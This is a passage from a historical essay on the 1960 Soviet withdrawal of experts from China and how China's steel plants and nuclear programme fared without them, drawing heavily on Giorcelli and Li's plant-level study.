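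Soviet experts are also often said to have taken blueprints with them. Spengler writes that operating and construction documents went back to the Soviet Union, but he gives no source. The Chinese leaders did not make this accusation in the section on the experts in their 1964 letter, although it would have strengthened their case. Some experts may well have taken blueprints home, but it is unclear how many plants this affected.

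### How many left

The figures 1,390, 343 and 257 appeared in an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, on 4 December 1963, which Taiwan Today quoted in English. The party repeated them in its letter two months later, as have many later accounts. Another *People's Daily* statement, also quoted by Taiwan Today, gave "1,300 or more". The repetition adds little evidence for the figures, because they all come from the same government.

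Khrushchev's estimate of about 1,500 is a better check, because he gave it in a secret letter at the time and had no reason to match a Chinese figure that appeared three years later. The two differ by only 8 per cent, which could come from rounding or from counting military advisers differently. The number of experts is therefore fairly reliable. The figures of 343 and 257 have no such confirmation, and the 343 includes supplements, so China had fewer than 343 separate contracts.

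| Date | Soviet experts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,419 in China | Pantsov and Pivovarov |
| Up to June 1960 | 12,155 employed in total | Zhang Jing |
| July 1960 | about 1,500 in China | Khrushchev |
| July 1960 | 1,390 withdrawn | Chinese party letter |
| End of 1960 | 418 in China | Zhang Jing |

By July 1960 the number of Soviet experts in China had already fallen by about 40 per cent from its 1958 level. Only about one in nine of all those China had employed was still there to be recalled, though the total may double-count experts who came twice.

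Zhang Jing counts 418 experts at the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with a complete withdrawal. She may be using a broader definition of "expert", a word that Chinese institutions used loosely. The academy applied it even to Soviet researchers who had come to study. By about 1962 only eight experts from socialist countries remained.

Most of the experts left quickly. Time's *The Frigid Friends* described trainloads of Soviet technicians and their families leaving Beijing, Guangzhou, Shanghai and Shenyang over a fortnight. The official explanation was that their contracts had expired. At the academy, this fit about half of the experts. Of the 41 who had left by 29 August, 22 had completed their tasks and 19 had not. The last two left on 14 September.

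### Why Moscow did it

Historians who have worked in the archives tend to hold Mao largely responsible for the break between the two countries, but they disagree about his reasons. *Mao, Khrushchev, and China's Split with the USSR* (Roberts, Levine and colleagues, 2010) discusses Lorenz Lüthi's influential book on the subject, which argues that ideology was central and that Mao stirred up conflict with Moscow to help him push radical policies through at home. Roberts thinks Mao's wish to stay in power explains more than his ideas do. Several reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable IX 25* also doubt that ideology was so important.

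The historian Shen Zhihua puts more weight on power politics. Drawing on Chinese and Russian archives, he and his co-author Xia argue that Khrushchev agreed to help China with nuclear energy in 1954 because he needed Mao's support against rivals in Moscow. China's confrontation with the United States over Taiwan in 1958 then alarmed him, and he began to withdraw that help. If they are right, Soviet aid depended on Soviet politics even when relations were good.

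Roberts calls Soviet policy in these years largely reactive, which is fair for the quarrel as a whole but less so for July 1960. Khrushchev could have removed the experts in stages, or only from the places where they had complained. He chose the kind of sudden withdrawal that Liu had warned against four years earlier.

### What China still had

When the Soviet experts left in 1960, the Chinese kept the knowledge that those experts and their predecessors had taught them. Several thousand Chinese students were also in the Soviet Union in 1958 alone, so the total over the decade must have been higher. Li Zhang writes that those who returned became the core of China's researchers in every discipline. Chinese newspapers had complained since 1955 that students abroad were learning things poorly suited to Chinese conditions, but these students had studied modern science and could read Russian.

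China had trained many more people at home. By official figures, the number of engineering students rose from 30,300 in 1949–50 to 177,600 in 1957–58. In 1953 Chinese presses printed more than three million copies of 256 Russian textbooks. Some of the country's scientific traditions also predated the alliance. The academy had grown out of research institutes founded before 1949, which were already strong in fields such as geology and botany.

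The supply of experienced researchers was much smaller. Spengler cites estimates that the academy had 7,786 scientific staff in 1960, but only 958 were fully trained, compared with 201 in 1949. In 1957 it advertised 361 places on a four-year research course and found only 268 qualified applicants. China had never worked on platinum and other precious metals before the Soviet experts came, and when the experts left, inexperienced researchers faced problems they did not know how to solve.

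Published counts of the completed plants differ. Spengler writes that 154 of 336 large projects were ready when the aid stopped. Bert Whyte, a journalist who had lived in China, quoted a 1964 speech by the Soviet official Mikhail Suslov, who claimed more than 200. Suslov's count included individual workshops, and he was defending the Soviet record, so 154 is probably closer to the number of whole plants.

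China may have been able, or nearly able, to run those plants on its own. It was much further from being able to design them, because few Chinese specialists had helped design what the Soviet Union supplied. Spengler argues that the agreements might even have preserved the gap. The Soviet Union provided advanced heavy industry, while China was to offer things like light-industry methods and crop samples.

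### Self-reliance before and after 1960

Chinese leaders made self-reliance a virtue after the withdrawal, but they had already been moving towards it for years. In January 1956 Zhou criticised officials who copied the Soviet Union hastily and mechanically. In 1959 Mao faulted Soviet economists for favouring specialisation and foreign trade, because he thought socialist countries should be as self-sufficient as possible.

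Science policy had also changed before the withdrawal. From 1958 the party wanted research tied more closely to production, with workers and peasants taking part, and from 1959 it set up evening and weekend courses for them. Spengler concludes that the withdrawal only reinforced this policy. China could expect few new Soviet designs, so it made sense to adapt the machines and plans it already had. Defence research was exempt from the policy, and the established institutes carried on almost undisturbed. Many of their scientists remained loyal to Soviet methods.

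China began repaying its Soviet loans in 1956, mostly in farm products, and the payments were a heavy burden well before the break. In their letter of February 1964, the Chinese leaders wrote that China had been paying for many years and was still doing so. China had therefore not cleared the debt within three years of the withdrawal, although another common story is that it repaid the loans early out of defiance. It may still have finished ahead of schedule.

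China still bought foreign technology and hired foreigners while it pursued self-reliance. In the early 1960s it bought 84 sets of industrial equipment and technology from Japan and nine West European countries, despite the Western embargo. It hired 45 people from capitalist countries in 1961 and 84 in 1962, mainly as language teachers, translators and editors. It needed them partly because it had closed most university English departments in 1952 and concentrated on Russian, which left too few people able to learn from countries other than the Soviet Union. In 1964 the government made English the first foreign language in schools and planned for twice as many students of English as of Russian after 1970.

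By November 1963, China had chosen to manage without Soviet experts. When the Soviet government offered that month to send some again, Chinese leaders refused because they no longer trusted it. They added that they would gladly send Chinese experts if the Soviet economy needed them.

### Did the withdrawal wreck China's economy?

Chinese leaders said the withdrawal had inflicted "enormous losses". Some later accounts call it a main cause of China's economic collapse around 1960. But even the *People's Daily* editorial of 1963 listed three years of natural disasters first and the withdrawal second. It left out the Great Leap Forward, which was the party's own responsibility.

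The famine began in 1959, so the withdrawal cannot have started it. Zhang Jing also dates the economic disasters of the Great Leap and the communes to late 1959 and early 1960, before the Soviet note. Roberts puts the deaths from the Great Leap at no fewer than twenty million. The experts who left worked in some 250 enterprises and institutions, about six in each, and had little to do with the harvest. The Soviet Union also sent China food in 1961 and 1962.

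The causes are harder to separate in industry. *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970* reports that industrial output almost halved between 1959 and 1962, a period that includes the withdrawal. It attributes the fall to the Great Leap, though its writers had every reason to play down Moscow's part. Still, a comparison of industries supports that explanation. If missing experts had been the main problem, the industries that relied on them should have suffered most.

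| Product | Fall in output, 1959–62 | Soviet projects in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 13 per cent | Many power stations |
| Steel | 46 per cent | The largest share of the money |
| Cotton cloth | about 50 per cent | Almost none |

Cloth production fell by half, even though the 156 Projects that Giorcelli and Li study were large, capital-intensive complexes, mostly in heavy industry. Electricity production held up much better. The comparison is rough, since a cotton shortage could stop a mill however good its engineers were. But that shortage would have come from failures in farming, and Soviet engineers at a power station could have done nothing about it.

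The withdrawal did more damage where work was unfinished. A plant waiting for Soviet drawings, or for someone to adjust its new machines, could lose months or years. Even there, the damage is hard to measure because the party decided in January 1961 to cut construction. From the middle of that year it stopped building in industry and transport, including on some nearly complete projects. A half-built factory that lost its engineers in August 1960 might have lost its funding a year later anyway.

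## Steel plants that received Soviet training and plants that did not

Giorcelli and Li's study of the Chinese steel industry is probably the best evidence on what a sudden loss of foreign experts does. They followed 304 similar plants that the Soviet Union had agreed to help build, using annual reports from 1949 to 2000. Some plants had finished their training when the Soviet experts left, and others had not. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of losing the experts from the effects of the many other things that went wrong in China at the time, which cannot be done with a single half-built factory.

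### How the plants ended up in three groups

The 304 plants belonged to 20 industrial clusters of about 15 plants each, and each plant was to be modeled on one of 14 plants in the Soviet Union. China needed steel too urgently to wait for Soviet machinery, so it started all the plants with old Chinese equipment, which it planned to replace as the Soviet deliveries arrived.

The deliveries came late partly because Soviet factories had to make much of the machinery specially and often lacked the capacity. They worked under such pressure that fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment intended for China. Some of the machinery was so new that the Soviet experts had to learn to run it before they could teach anyone else. China could not easily send the machinery that arrived to its most promising plants, because each set was meant for a copy of a particular Soviet plant.

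When the aid stopped in July 1960, 98 plants had received both Soviet machines and Soviet training. Another 91 had the machines but no training, and 115 had neither and kept using their old Chinese equipment. No plant had received training without machines, so the comparison cannot show what Soviet training would have achieved by itself.

### Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan

Three plants in northern China, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to copy the Red October works in Volgograd. While the plants waited for Soviet furnaces, Chinese engineers fitted them with old electric furnaces that coastal factories around Qingdao no longer used. In 1957 the Soviet Union shipped new blast furnaces to Baotou and Tangshan. Soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The Soviet Union promised to build another but never did.

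One Soviet team was to teach at Baotou and then at Tangshan. It first had to master the new furnaces, then wait while its translators learned Chinese. It reached China in 1958 and began teaching at Baotou, but Moscow recalled it before it got to Tangshan.

Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, visited all three plants in the early 1960s.

| Plant | Soviet furnace | Soviet training | What Clark saw |
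|---|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Yes | Yes | A modern works with systematic quality control and good steel |
| Tangshan | Yes | No | A modern works with many flawed products and enormous amounts of scrap |
| Taiyuan | No | No | A works that looked new from a distance but had 1930s machinery inside |

Tangshan is the most interesting of the three plants because it had the same furnace as Baotou. Clark wrote that its workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking". They could keep the plant running, so it had a kind of operating independence, but they did not know how to find out why a batch of steel had gone wrong. Clark was only one witness, and he published his descriptions about ten years after his visit. Giorcelli and Li's figures for all 304 plants show whether the three he saw were typical.

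### Output over forty years

Giorcelli and Li estimated the effects of machines and training together, with an equation that in simplified form is

log(output) = plant + year + β(τ) × machines + γ(τ) × training + error

Here τ is the number of years since the plant received its Soviet aid, or should have received it. The "plant" term removes the effect of anything permanent about a plant, such as a good site, and the "year" term removes the effect of anything that affected all plants in the same year. "Machines" is 1 for a plant that got Soviet machinery and 0 otherwise, and "training" is 1 for a plant that got training as well. β is the difference in log output between plants that got only machines and plants that got neither, and γ is the difference between trained plants and plants that got only machines. Because output is in logarithms, a γ of 0.175 means that trained plants made e^0.175,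 or about 1.19, times as much steel as plants with only machines.

Soviet machines alone made no clear difference to output for the first two years, probably because workers struggled to run them. After seven years, plants with only the machines produced 12.0 per cent more than plants with neither machines nor training. Their lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Output at the plants that had received neither hardly changed over the whole period, so the plants with only machines had lost most or all of the benefit of steelmaking equipment that was once among the best in the world.

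Training made a difference much sooner. Trained plants produced 7.9 per cent more than machine-only plants after two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 and 48.7 per cent more after 40. They used about the same number of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron, so nearly all of the difference was in productivity, which was 46.4 per cent higher after 40 years.

These large differences built up slowly. A gap of 48.7 per cent after 40 years averages about 1 per cent a year. A manager comparing one year's output with the last would hardly have noticed it, and someone who visited in 1965 to see whether the plants were coping without the experts might easily have concluded that training mattered little.

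### What the trained plants did differently

Some of what the Soviet experts taught was simple. Chinese plants had been taking 50 minutes to measure the chemical composition of the hot metal. The experts' method of systematic sampling cut this to two minutes, so workers could correct a batch while it was still in the furnace instead of discovering afterwards that it was useless. The experts also taught engineers to service machines on a schedule rather than wait for them to break down.

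| Trained plants compared with machine-only plants | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Crude steel produced | 5.7 per cent more | 23.2 per cent more |
| Pig iron produced | 4.7 per cent less | 17.2 per cent less |
| Output scrapped for poor quality | 7.2 per cent less | 16.3 per cent less |
| Planned work as a share of all maintenance | 15 points higher | 30 points higher |
| Plants using oxygen converters | 25 points more | 65 points more |
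| Plants using continuous casting | no clear difference | 78 points more |

Pig iron is the brittle, carbon-rich metal that comes out of a blast furnace, and it is worth less than steel. A plant aiming only to meet its quota could produce a lot of it. Trained plants made less pig iron and more steel. They also held smaller stocks of unsold steel, which suggests that customers wanted what they made.

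A manual could have described the sampling method and the maintenance schedule. Giorcelli and Li, relying on earlier histories, write that the departing experts took all the relevant materials with them. As with the blueprints, it is unclear how many plants this affected. But if the account is right, many machine-only plants lost written instructions as well as teachers. The study therefore shows that training mattered, but not how much of its value was tacit knowledge that no document could have replaced.

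The last two rows of the table matter more for design independence, because they cover techniques whose machines the Soviet experts had not installed. In the 1960s steelmakers around the world were adopting the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten pig iron to burn off carbon. Later in the decade the Soviet equipment was made obsolete by continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into long pieces ready for rolling. Workers had previously poured the steel into moulds to set as ingots. According to Giorcelli and Li, the trained plants developed the oxygen process within China, when the country had little contact with foreign steelmakers. Machine-only plants were no more likely to adopt either technique than plants that had received nothing.

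The plants had some money for these improvements, because the state took most of their profits but let them keep between about 7.7 and 18.1 million yuan a year on average. The oxygen process cost 26 million yuan to develop and introduce at Anshan, and a continuous caster cost 44 million. Giorcelli and Li estimate that about six years of retained profits would pay for such improvements. By the same figures, a plant would need between four and nine years to afford both if it spent its retained profits on nothing else. All three groups kept similar shares of their profits, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain why the machine-only plants fell behind.

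The gap kept growing even as the people trained in the late 1950s retired, probably because the trained plants taught others. They opened schools for technicians, trained their own engineers and set up research laboratories, which the Soviet experts had encouraged. After 20 years they employed about 7 per cent more engineers and other highly skilled staff than machine-only plants, and about 7 per cent fewer unskilled workers. Their schools were especially valuable during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, Mao's campaign to purge the country of capitalist influences, when most advanced education in China stopped.

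### Suppliers, customers and other industries

The clusters also contained 684 smaller plants that supplied the 304 or bought from them, and were not entitled to Soviet aid. Those that dealt with a machine-only plant produced about 10 per cent more than those that dealt with a plant that had received nothing, but they were no more productive. They presumably produced more because the plant they dealt with was busier. Those that dealt with a trained plant produced a further 20.3 per cent more and were 19.2 per cent more productive. The trained plants offered courses to engineers and technicians from related firms, so some of the Soviet training reached people who had never met a Soviet expert.

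Giorcelli and Li also checked other industries. In 1985, firms that had received only Soviet machines did no better than firms that had received neither machines nor training. Firms that had received both produced 41.5 per cent more value than firms with only the machines, and between 1998 and 2013 the difference was 52.0 per cent. These figures are much less certain than those for steel because there were only 139 projects across all industries, but they suggest that steel was not a special case.

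### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison is fair only if the three groups would have done equally well with equal aid. Giorcelli and Li have good evidence that the groups started out alike. In the year before its aid was due, the average plant in each group had about 3,500 workers and roughly 370 engineers and made nearly the same amount of steel. The Soviet Union had planned to send the groups equipment of similar value at similar times. The groups were equally close to coal, and their output had followed the same trend for five years. Later, the government gave them similar inputs and quotas, and the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and changes of local party officials affected them about equally.

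Some differences between plants may not show up in such records. A well-run plant, for example, might have pressed harder for its experts and would have done better even without them. But China had little influence over what arrived and when, since Soviet officials often did not answer its complaints. A factory fire in the Soviet Union was also unrelated to how well the Taiyuan plant was managed.

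The training dates are more puzzling. On average, the trained plants were due to receive their experts in 1958 or 1959, and experts usually came late. Yet Giorcelli and Li treat all but nine of these plants as having finished a three-year course by July 1960, and the other nine as having completed 32 to 35 months. Even the team at Baotou, which arrived in 1958, cannot have taught for much more than two and a half years. Many plants probably received less training than Giorcelli and Li assume. If so, the results are even more impressive, because a shorter course was enough to improve a plant's later performance.

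Chinese production figures from the Mao years may be exaggerated, since both managers and officials had reasons to inflate them. Giorcelli and Li argue that their plant reports are more reliable than the published statistics, because the Steel Association compiled them for internal use and others in the industry checked them. Customers could also count the steel they received. After 1960, the government had more reason to play down the value of Soviet help than to exaggerate it.

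These arguments are reasonable, but some doubts remain. Before the aid arrived, reported output varied by only about 3 or 4 per cent from plant to plant within each group, while the number of workers varied by 20 to 30 per cent. Giorcelli and Li attribute the uniformity to the old Chinese equipment that all the plants used. It could also mean that managers reported planned rather than actual output. The study's summary table gives the average plant an output of about 600 million tons, which is impossible, so there must be an error in the units. That error would not change percentage comparisons, but it makes the data somewhat less trustworthy.

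False reporting would distort the results only if trained plants exaggerated more than the others and kept doing so for 40 years. That seems unlikely, particularly after 1978, when the plants began selling to foreign customers who could refuse bad steel.

The finding about machines has also changed. In an early draft, Giorcelli and Li reported that Soviet technology had large and lasting effects, which training then increased. In their 2022 version, they reported that machines alone had short-lived effects, and the manuscript of May 2026 reports the same. The finding that training helped appears in every version, so it deserves more confidence than the exact rate at which the machines' benefit faded.

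### The counties around the plants

A successful plant does not necessarily make the area around it successful. *Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026) compares 98 counties that had a Soviet-aided plant in or near them with 98 similar counties that did not. It counts 149 such plants across all industries, ten more than Giorcelli and Li.

Planners did not choose the sites at random, so simply comparing counties with and without plants could mislead. Heblich and colleagues addressed this by using the planners' fear of air raids. In the early 1950s American and Taiwanese bombers could reach most of China, so planners favoured places that fighters from Soviet and North Korean bases could protect. After the break with Moscow, the Soviet bases became a threat. Safety from bombers in 1953 therefore helps to explain which counties got a plant, but has less to do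 with where China invested later.

In 1982 the host counties produced about 80 per cent more per person than the others, but by 2010 they produced nearly 20 per cent less. The Soviet-aided plants were still doing well, but they accounted for only about 2 per cent of the value produced in their counties. The other factories there were roughly a quarter less productive than similar factories elsewhere and applied for about 30 per cent fewer patents. Suppliers and customers of the big plants innovated less than their counterparts in other counties, perhaps because they could rely on a large, stable plant nearby. Graduates who might have started businesses were more likely to move away.

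The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Giorcelli and Li's finding that suppliers and customers benefited. A firm that supplied Baotou could be more productive than one that supplied Tangshan and still be less productive than a similar firm in a county with no Soviet-aided plant. Both groups of researchers think their results are compatible, and they are probably right about the firms.

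The two studies' findings about whole counties are harder to reconcile. Giorcelli and Li found that counties with trained plants had 16.6 per cent more private firms than counties with machine-only plants, and more technical schools per inhabitant. Heblich and colleagues found that the decline of the host counties depended little on the type of plant or on how complete the Soviet aid had been. If trained plants helped their counties, the benefit was apparently too small to prevent the decline. The Soviet training taught people to make steel well and keep improving their methods, but it did not help the surrounding towns find other work when the economy changed.

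### Japanese engineers before the Soviet ones

*Reconstructing China* (King 2015) uses Chinese Foreign Ministry files to trace how the Communist Party employed Japanese engineers in Manchuria before Soviet experts replaced them. In October 1948 the Party set up a committee to manage the remaining Japanese, and the committee soon began sorting them by skill.

King's deliberately low count is at least 2,400 Japanese technicians and skilled workers in the north-east, compared with at most a few hundred Soviet technicians before late 1952. The committee classed 12 per cent of the Japanese as technicians and 23 per cent as skilled workers. If those shares applied to the 20,797 Japanese whom officials counted in June 1950, about 7,000 of them were technicians or skilled workers.

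At the Hegang coal mine, which had more than 1,200 Japanese workers, the Japanese introduced longwall mining, in which miners cut the whole coal face in a single slice. It was safer and more efficient than the old method, and the committee spread it to other mines. In late 1950 the committee put Japanese technicians in charge of four of Hegang's six sites. Elsewhere Japanese engineers developed a drill that, by the committee's estimate, raised mining output by 40 per cent. Seki Hiroyuki, a ceramics engineer in the port of Dalian, trained young Chinese researchers and translated Japanese textbooks for them. China thus gained both codified and tacit knowledge from the Japanese.

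Switching from Japanese to Soviet teachers also caused trouble. In October 1949 the *People's Daily* described an old railway labourer in Dalian whose rivets kept failing, causing storage tanks to leak. A Soviet technician told him to heat the tanks first, because metal contracts in the cold. The labourer refused, saying the Japanese had run the railway for more than 40 years and had never riveted like that. The newspaper blamed his "blind worship of capitalism". A kinder explanation is that he had spent his life learning one method and saw no reason to trust a newcomer.

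The Korean War began in 1950, and China was soon fighting the United States. China's leaders had become convinced that industry decided modern wars, so they delayed the return of skilled Japanese to Japan. But Japan was supplying the American forces, and fear of spies led the committee to stop Japanese residents from leaving the cities where they lived or sending letters abroad.

Most of the Japanese had left by 1953, but China had replaced them with other foreigners, so their departure does not count as an earlier success at doing without foreign experts. In 1960 China had no other group to turn to. Giorcelli and Li got similar results when they repeated their calculations without any of the plants in Manchuria, so the Japanese do not explain the success of the trained steel plants.

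### Buying from the West again

China had bought 84 sets of equipment and technology from Japan and Western Europe by the mid-1960s, so Giorcelli and Li overstate its self-reliance when they describe it as relying almost entirely on its own resources for about 20 years after the break with Moscow. According to King's *China‒Japan Relations after World War II*, Japan became China's most important economic partner in 1971. Some foreign machinery and knowledge was therefore coming in even before the country opened up, and a steel plant that improved its methods in these years may not have worked everything out alone.

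From 1978 China bought from abroad far more openly. It signed contracts with suppliers in the United States, Japan and Western Europe for machines, licences and consulting. By then the Soviet equipment was about 20 years old, and China could not, or did not want to, replace all of it with Chinese designs.

The equipment each steel plant imported indicates how independent it had become. Trained plants imported about 15 per cent less equipment than machine-only plants to replace their existing equipment, but 20.4 per cent more to add to it. Engineers who add a foreign machine to an existing production line have to know what the line lacks and whether the new machine will work with the rest. A plant whose engineers don't know this may have to buy a whole line and depend on the seller to make it work.

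The trained plants also exported 33.9 per cent more steel to Western countries than machine-only plants, and made 32.0 per cent more steel that exceeded international standards. Once every plant could buy Western machines, machine-only plants exported no more than plants that had received nothing from the Soviet Union.

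## China's nuclear programme after Soviet help ended

China's nuclear programme lost its Soviet experts in the same summer as the steel plants, yet it tested its first atomic bomb four years later, on 16 October 1964. Its engineers had to design and build much of what the Soviet Union had not supplied, so they needed more than the Tangshan workers' ability to run operations without foreign experts. But the programme had several advantages over the steel plants, including about a year's warning.

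### What the Soviet Union taught

When Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao expressed interest in nuclear weapons and asked for his help. Khrushchev was surprised. He advised Mao to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor to train Chinese scientists. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) uses archives and interviews with participants to reconstruct what followed.

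In April 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to train Chinese physicists and technicians and to supply a reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. The equipment went to a site outside Beijing that became the Institute of Atomic Energy. Later that year the physicist Qian Sanqiang led a group of 39 people to study in the Soviet Union (Chen, 2025, *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*).

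In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a joint institute for nuclear research at Dubna, near Moscow. The Soviet Union paid half the costs and China a fifth, and the rules entitled every member to the scientific results. China sent more than 130 people. One of them, the physicist Wang Ganchang, worked there from 1956 to 1960 and became vice-director in 1959. He said his Soviet colleagues explained whatever the Chinese did not know. The Chinese did research alongside the people who taught them, which is a good way to acquire tacit knowledge.

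In May 1957 Evgeny Vorobyev, a close aide of the leading Soviet nuclear physicist Igor Kurchatov, came to teach at the Beijing institute with about a dozen specialists. They wrote courses and supervised experiments on the reactor, which started up in June 1958.

Shen and Xia write that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959. The 6,000 cannot all have been physicists, because by Chen's figures the institute had 377 research and technical staff at the end of 1956 and 1,884 staff with a college education in early 1960. The larger number probably includes all employees, such as workers and clerks. The trained staff therefore grew about fivefold, not a hundredfold, and even at that rate most of them must have been beginners.

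Until 1957 the Soviet Union avoided helping China develop nuclear weapons. That June Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him, and Mao supported Khrushchev. In October the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a complete nuclear industry and to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Shen and Xia conclude that Khrushchev was returning a political favour.

The timing supports them, but politics was not the only motive. In April 1954, six months before Mao's request, Kurchatov and the minister for the nuclear industry wrote a letter proposing to supply China with a reactor (Ichikawa 2019, *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*). They wanted to counter American nuclear research in Western Europe, but they also praised several Chinese physicists by name. Ichikawa suggests that Soviet scientists, cut off from the West by the Cold War, were eager to talk to colleagues who had recently worked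 there.

The number of Soviet specialists in the programme is uncertain. A former Chinese vice-minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry, but the figure in Russian sources is 640.

Soviet experts could pass on practical skills quickly. In early 1958 the Soviet Union sent 103 specialists to train a Chinese missile unit. They taught the soldiers one to one for three months, and then the Chinese organised the training themselves. In all, 1,357 people had learned to handle the equipment by late July. The Soviet army had already retired that type of missile, but the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen told the soldiers that it was a useful teaching tool because it would help them avoid mistakes.

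### What the experts could not teach

Officials in Moscow gave the experts conflicting instructions. In 1958 a senior official in the Soviet nuclear ministry told a group leaving for China to explain how to make the bomb. But each specialist was allowed to lecture only on the part of a 1951 design he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders had rejected a proposal to share a newer design. Ichikawa notes that one group of specialists arrived in June and left on 2 August, so the Chinese had about six weeks to question them.

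The Soviet Union placed stricter limits on what its experts could teach as relations with China worsened. Major General Aleksandr Savelyev went to China in the autumn of 1959 to train soldiers on missiles. His commander had told him to lecture only on equipment that China had already received, and to telephone Moscow if he was unsure. When Savelyev asked for guidance, the commander told him not to answer Chinese questions at all, in case he gave away a secret. These limits let students learn to use the equipment they had, but did not prepare them to build newer equipment themselves.

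Some experts did not know what they were allowed to disclose. A 1957 report to the Soviet party leadership described teachers in China who had not been briefed on this and, afraid of punishment, became passive or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Moscow may therefore have withheld more than it intended. Even Vorobyev, who wanted to help, struggled to answer his colleagues' questions without revealing what he knew about nuclear submarines.

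Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw China's advanced weapons research, believed that the Soviet Union wanted to stay well ahead and was offering outdated equipment for China to copy. Khrushchev later claimed that "we kept no secrets from them", which Shen and Xia rightly call an exaggeration. The Soviet refusals also show that the Chinese understood the subject well enough to ask about what their teachers had left out.

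### A year's warning

In 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the rival government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. This alarmed Khrushchev because it could have dragged the Soviet Union into a war. The two sides also quarrelled because China was slow to share an unexploded American missile it had recovered.

Soviet officials then stalled over the teaching model. They asked China to build a special storeroom for the model, objected that the room was not secure enough, and finally approved it. According to one Russian account, the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year because nobody gave the order to send it.

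On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leaders approved a letter suspending delivery of the model atomic bomb, and Zhou Enlai received it six days later. They said that delivering the model could wreck their talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. They proposed to reconsider in about two years, and argued that China would not need the model before then. In the meantime, Soviet experts would go on helping China build its nuclear industry.

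Chinese leaders did not wait to find out whether the suspension was temporary. In July Zhou told the ministers in charge that China would start from the beginning and take eight years to develop a bomb. The project was later code-named 596, after the year and month of the letter. The nuclear ministry planned to make a breakthrough in three years, master the technology in five and have a stock of bombs in eight. Zhou told it to drop work that was less urgent. In November Nie proposed that China rely mainly on its own efforts for the special materials it needed, and in December the party set up a group to organise research on these materials and their production.

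The Soviet experts stayed for most of the following year, so the Chinese could plan for their departure while still working with them. The steel plants had received no such letter, so a manager at Tangshan in early 1960 could reasonably have kept waiting for the team from Baotou.

By the summer of 1960 Chinese leaders expected little more Soviet help. On 3 July, about two weeks before the Soviet embassy's note, Nie reported to Mao that Moscow would no longer share defence technology. Chinese staff in the Soviet Union had kept asking for promised help, and the refusals made China look desperate. Nie told them to ask without pressing and to keep a record of what Moscow had promised but not delivered. He also admitted that relying on Soviet designs and imported sets of equipment in the early 1950s had encouraged a habit of "blindly holding out our hands".

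On 11 July Zhou set out how to deal with the remaining Soviet experts. Chinese staff should study hard with them, and if Moscow recalled anyone early, China should ask once for that person to stay. China should also buy essential technical material from the West. Zhou reminded officials that none of this would be useful without intensive study at home.

The experts at the Institute of Atomic Energy had already left in June. Five who were installing equipment at the nuclear fuel plant in Lanzhou, in the north-west, followed on 8 July, and the last experts in the nuclear industry had gone home by 23 August. According to Shen and Xia, the experts took important blueprints with them, but some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

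The Soviet Union had promised to help with 30 nuclear projects, but only nine were complete in September 1960. The designs for 14 were unfinished, and nine projects had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start a project again if they had not mastered a key technique.

### How China finished the work

Some of China's leading physicists had trained in the West long before Soviet experts arrived. Wang Ganchang earned his doctorate in Berlin in 1933 under Lise Meitner, who later helped discover nuclear fission. Qian Sanqiang worked in Paris in the laboratories of Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie. At the end of 1956 the Beijing institute had 19 senior specialists who had returned from abroad and knew how to do research without someone to give them the answers.

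China had nearly wasted these scientists' skills. Wang (2010) argues in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* that reliance on Soviet help made the government value its own scientists less. In the early 1950s, political campaigns humiliated many of them, especially those who had studied in the United States. The party took more interest in them in the mid-1950s because it wanted a nuclear bomb. In January 1955, Zhou complained that leading physicists were stuck in administrative jobs and said the government must "liberate" them.

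A nuclear science committee that the academy set up in 1958 published several journals and dozens of volumes, mostly translations of foreign work. Chen suggests that these were an important source of knowledge for the programme while China was cut off from foreign laboratories. As in Meiji Japan, a government body made written technical knowledge available to people who could not read the original languages.

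Much of the physical plant was in place too. The Lanzhou works was basically complete when the experts left, while workers had only just laid the foundations of another major facility, which would have produced a different nuclear material. China concentrated on the material to be made at Lanzhou, and Ichikawa thinks this was partly because that plant was closer to completion.

The programme could take people from almost anywhere in China. In its 1956 *Circular concerning the Transfer of Cadres and Workers*, which Shen and Xia reprint, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee assigned the programme 3,222 new graduates of universities and technical schools that year. The committee also ordered other departments to give up 1,895 officials and technicians and 5,055 workers within about three months. It conceded that this would cause hardship because many departments were already short of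 staff.

After the Soviet experts left, China's leadership transferred more staff to the nuclear ministry. In July 1961 it sent 86 senior scientific and technical staff and 92 managers and officials. It also told two universities to train specialists for the ministry, and certain factories to put the ministry's orders first.

The Beijing institute trained staff for the rest of the programme. Between 1959 and the middle of 1965 it sent 914 scientists and technicians to other organisations and trained another 1,706 people for the ministry's plants and institutes. Song Renqiong, who ran the ministry, compared the institute to an old hen. Like the steel plants whose staff the Soviets had trained, it kept producing new teachers after the original ones had left.

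Scattering the scientists could have left each group with only a piece of the problem. In November 1962 the party created a special commission of Zhou, seven deputy premiers and seven ministers to coordinate them. The commission was to carry out a plan for a test in 1964, and it could move staff, money and materials between departments. More than 30 of the academy's institutes took on over 300 research projects. According to Chen, the ministry had previously just given institutes a question to answer. Now its engineers explained the technical background and agreed on an approach with the researchers. Soviet experts had often been forbidden to do this.

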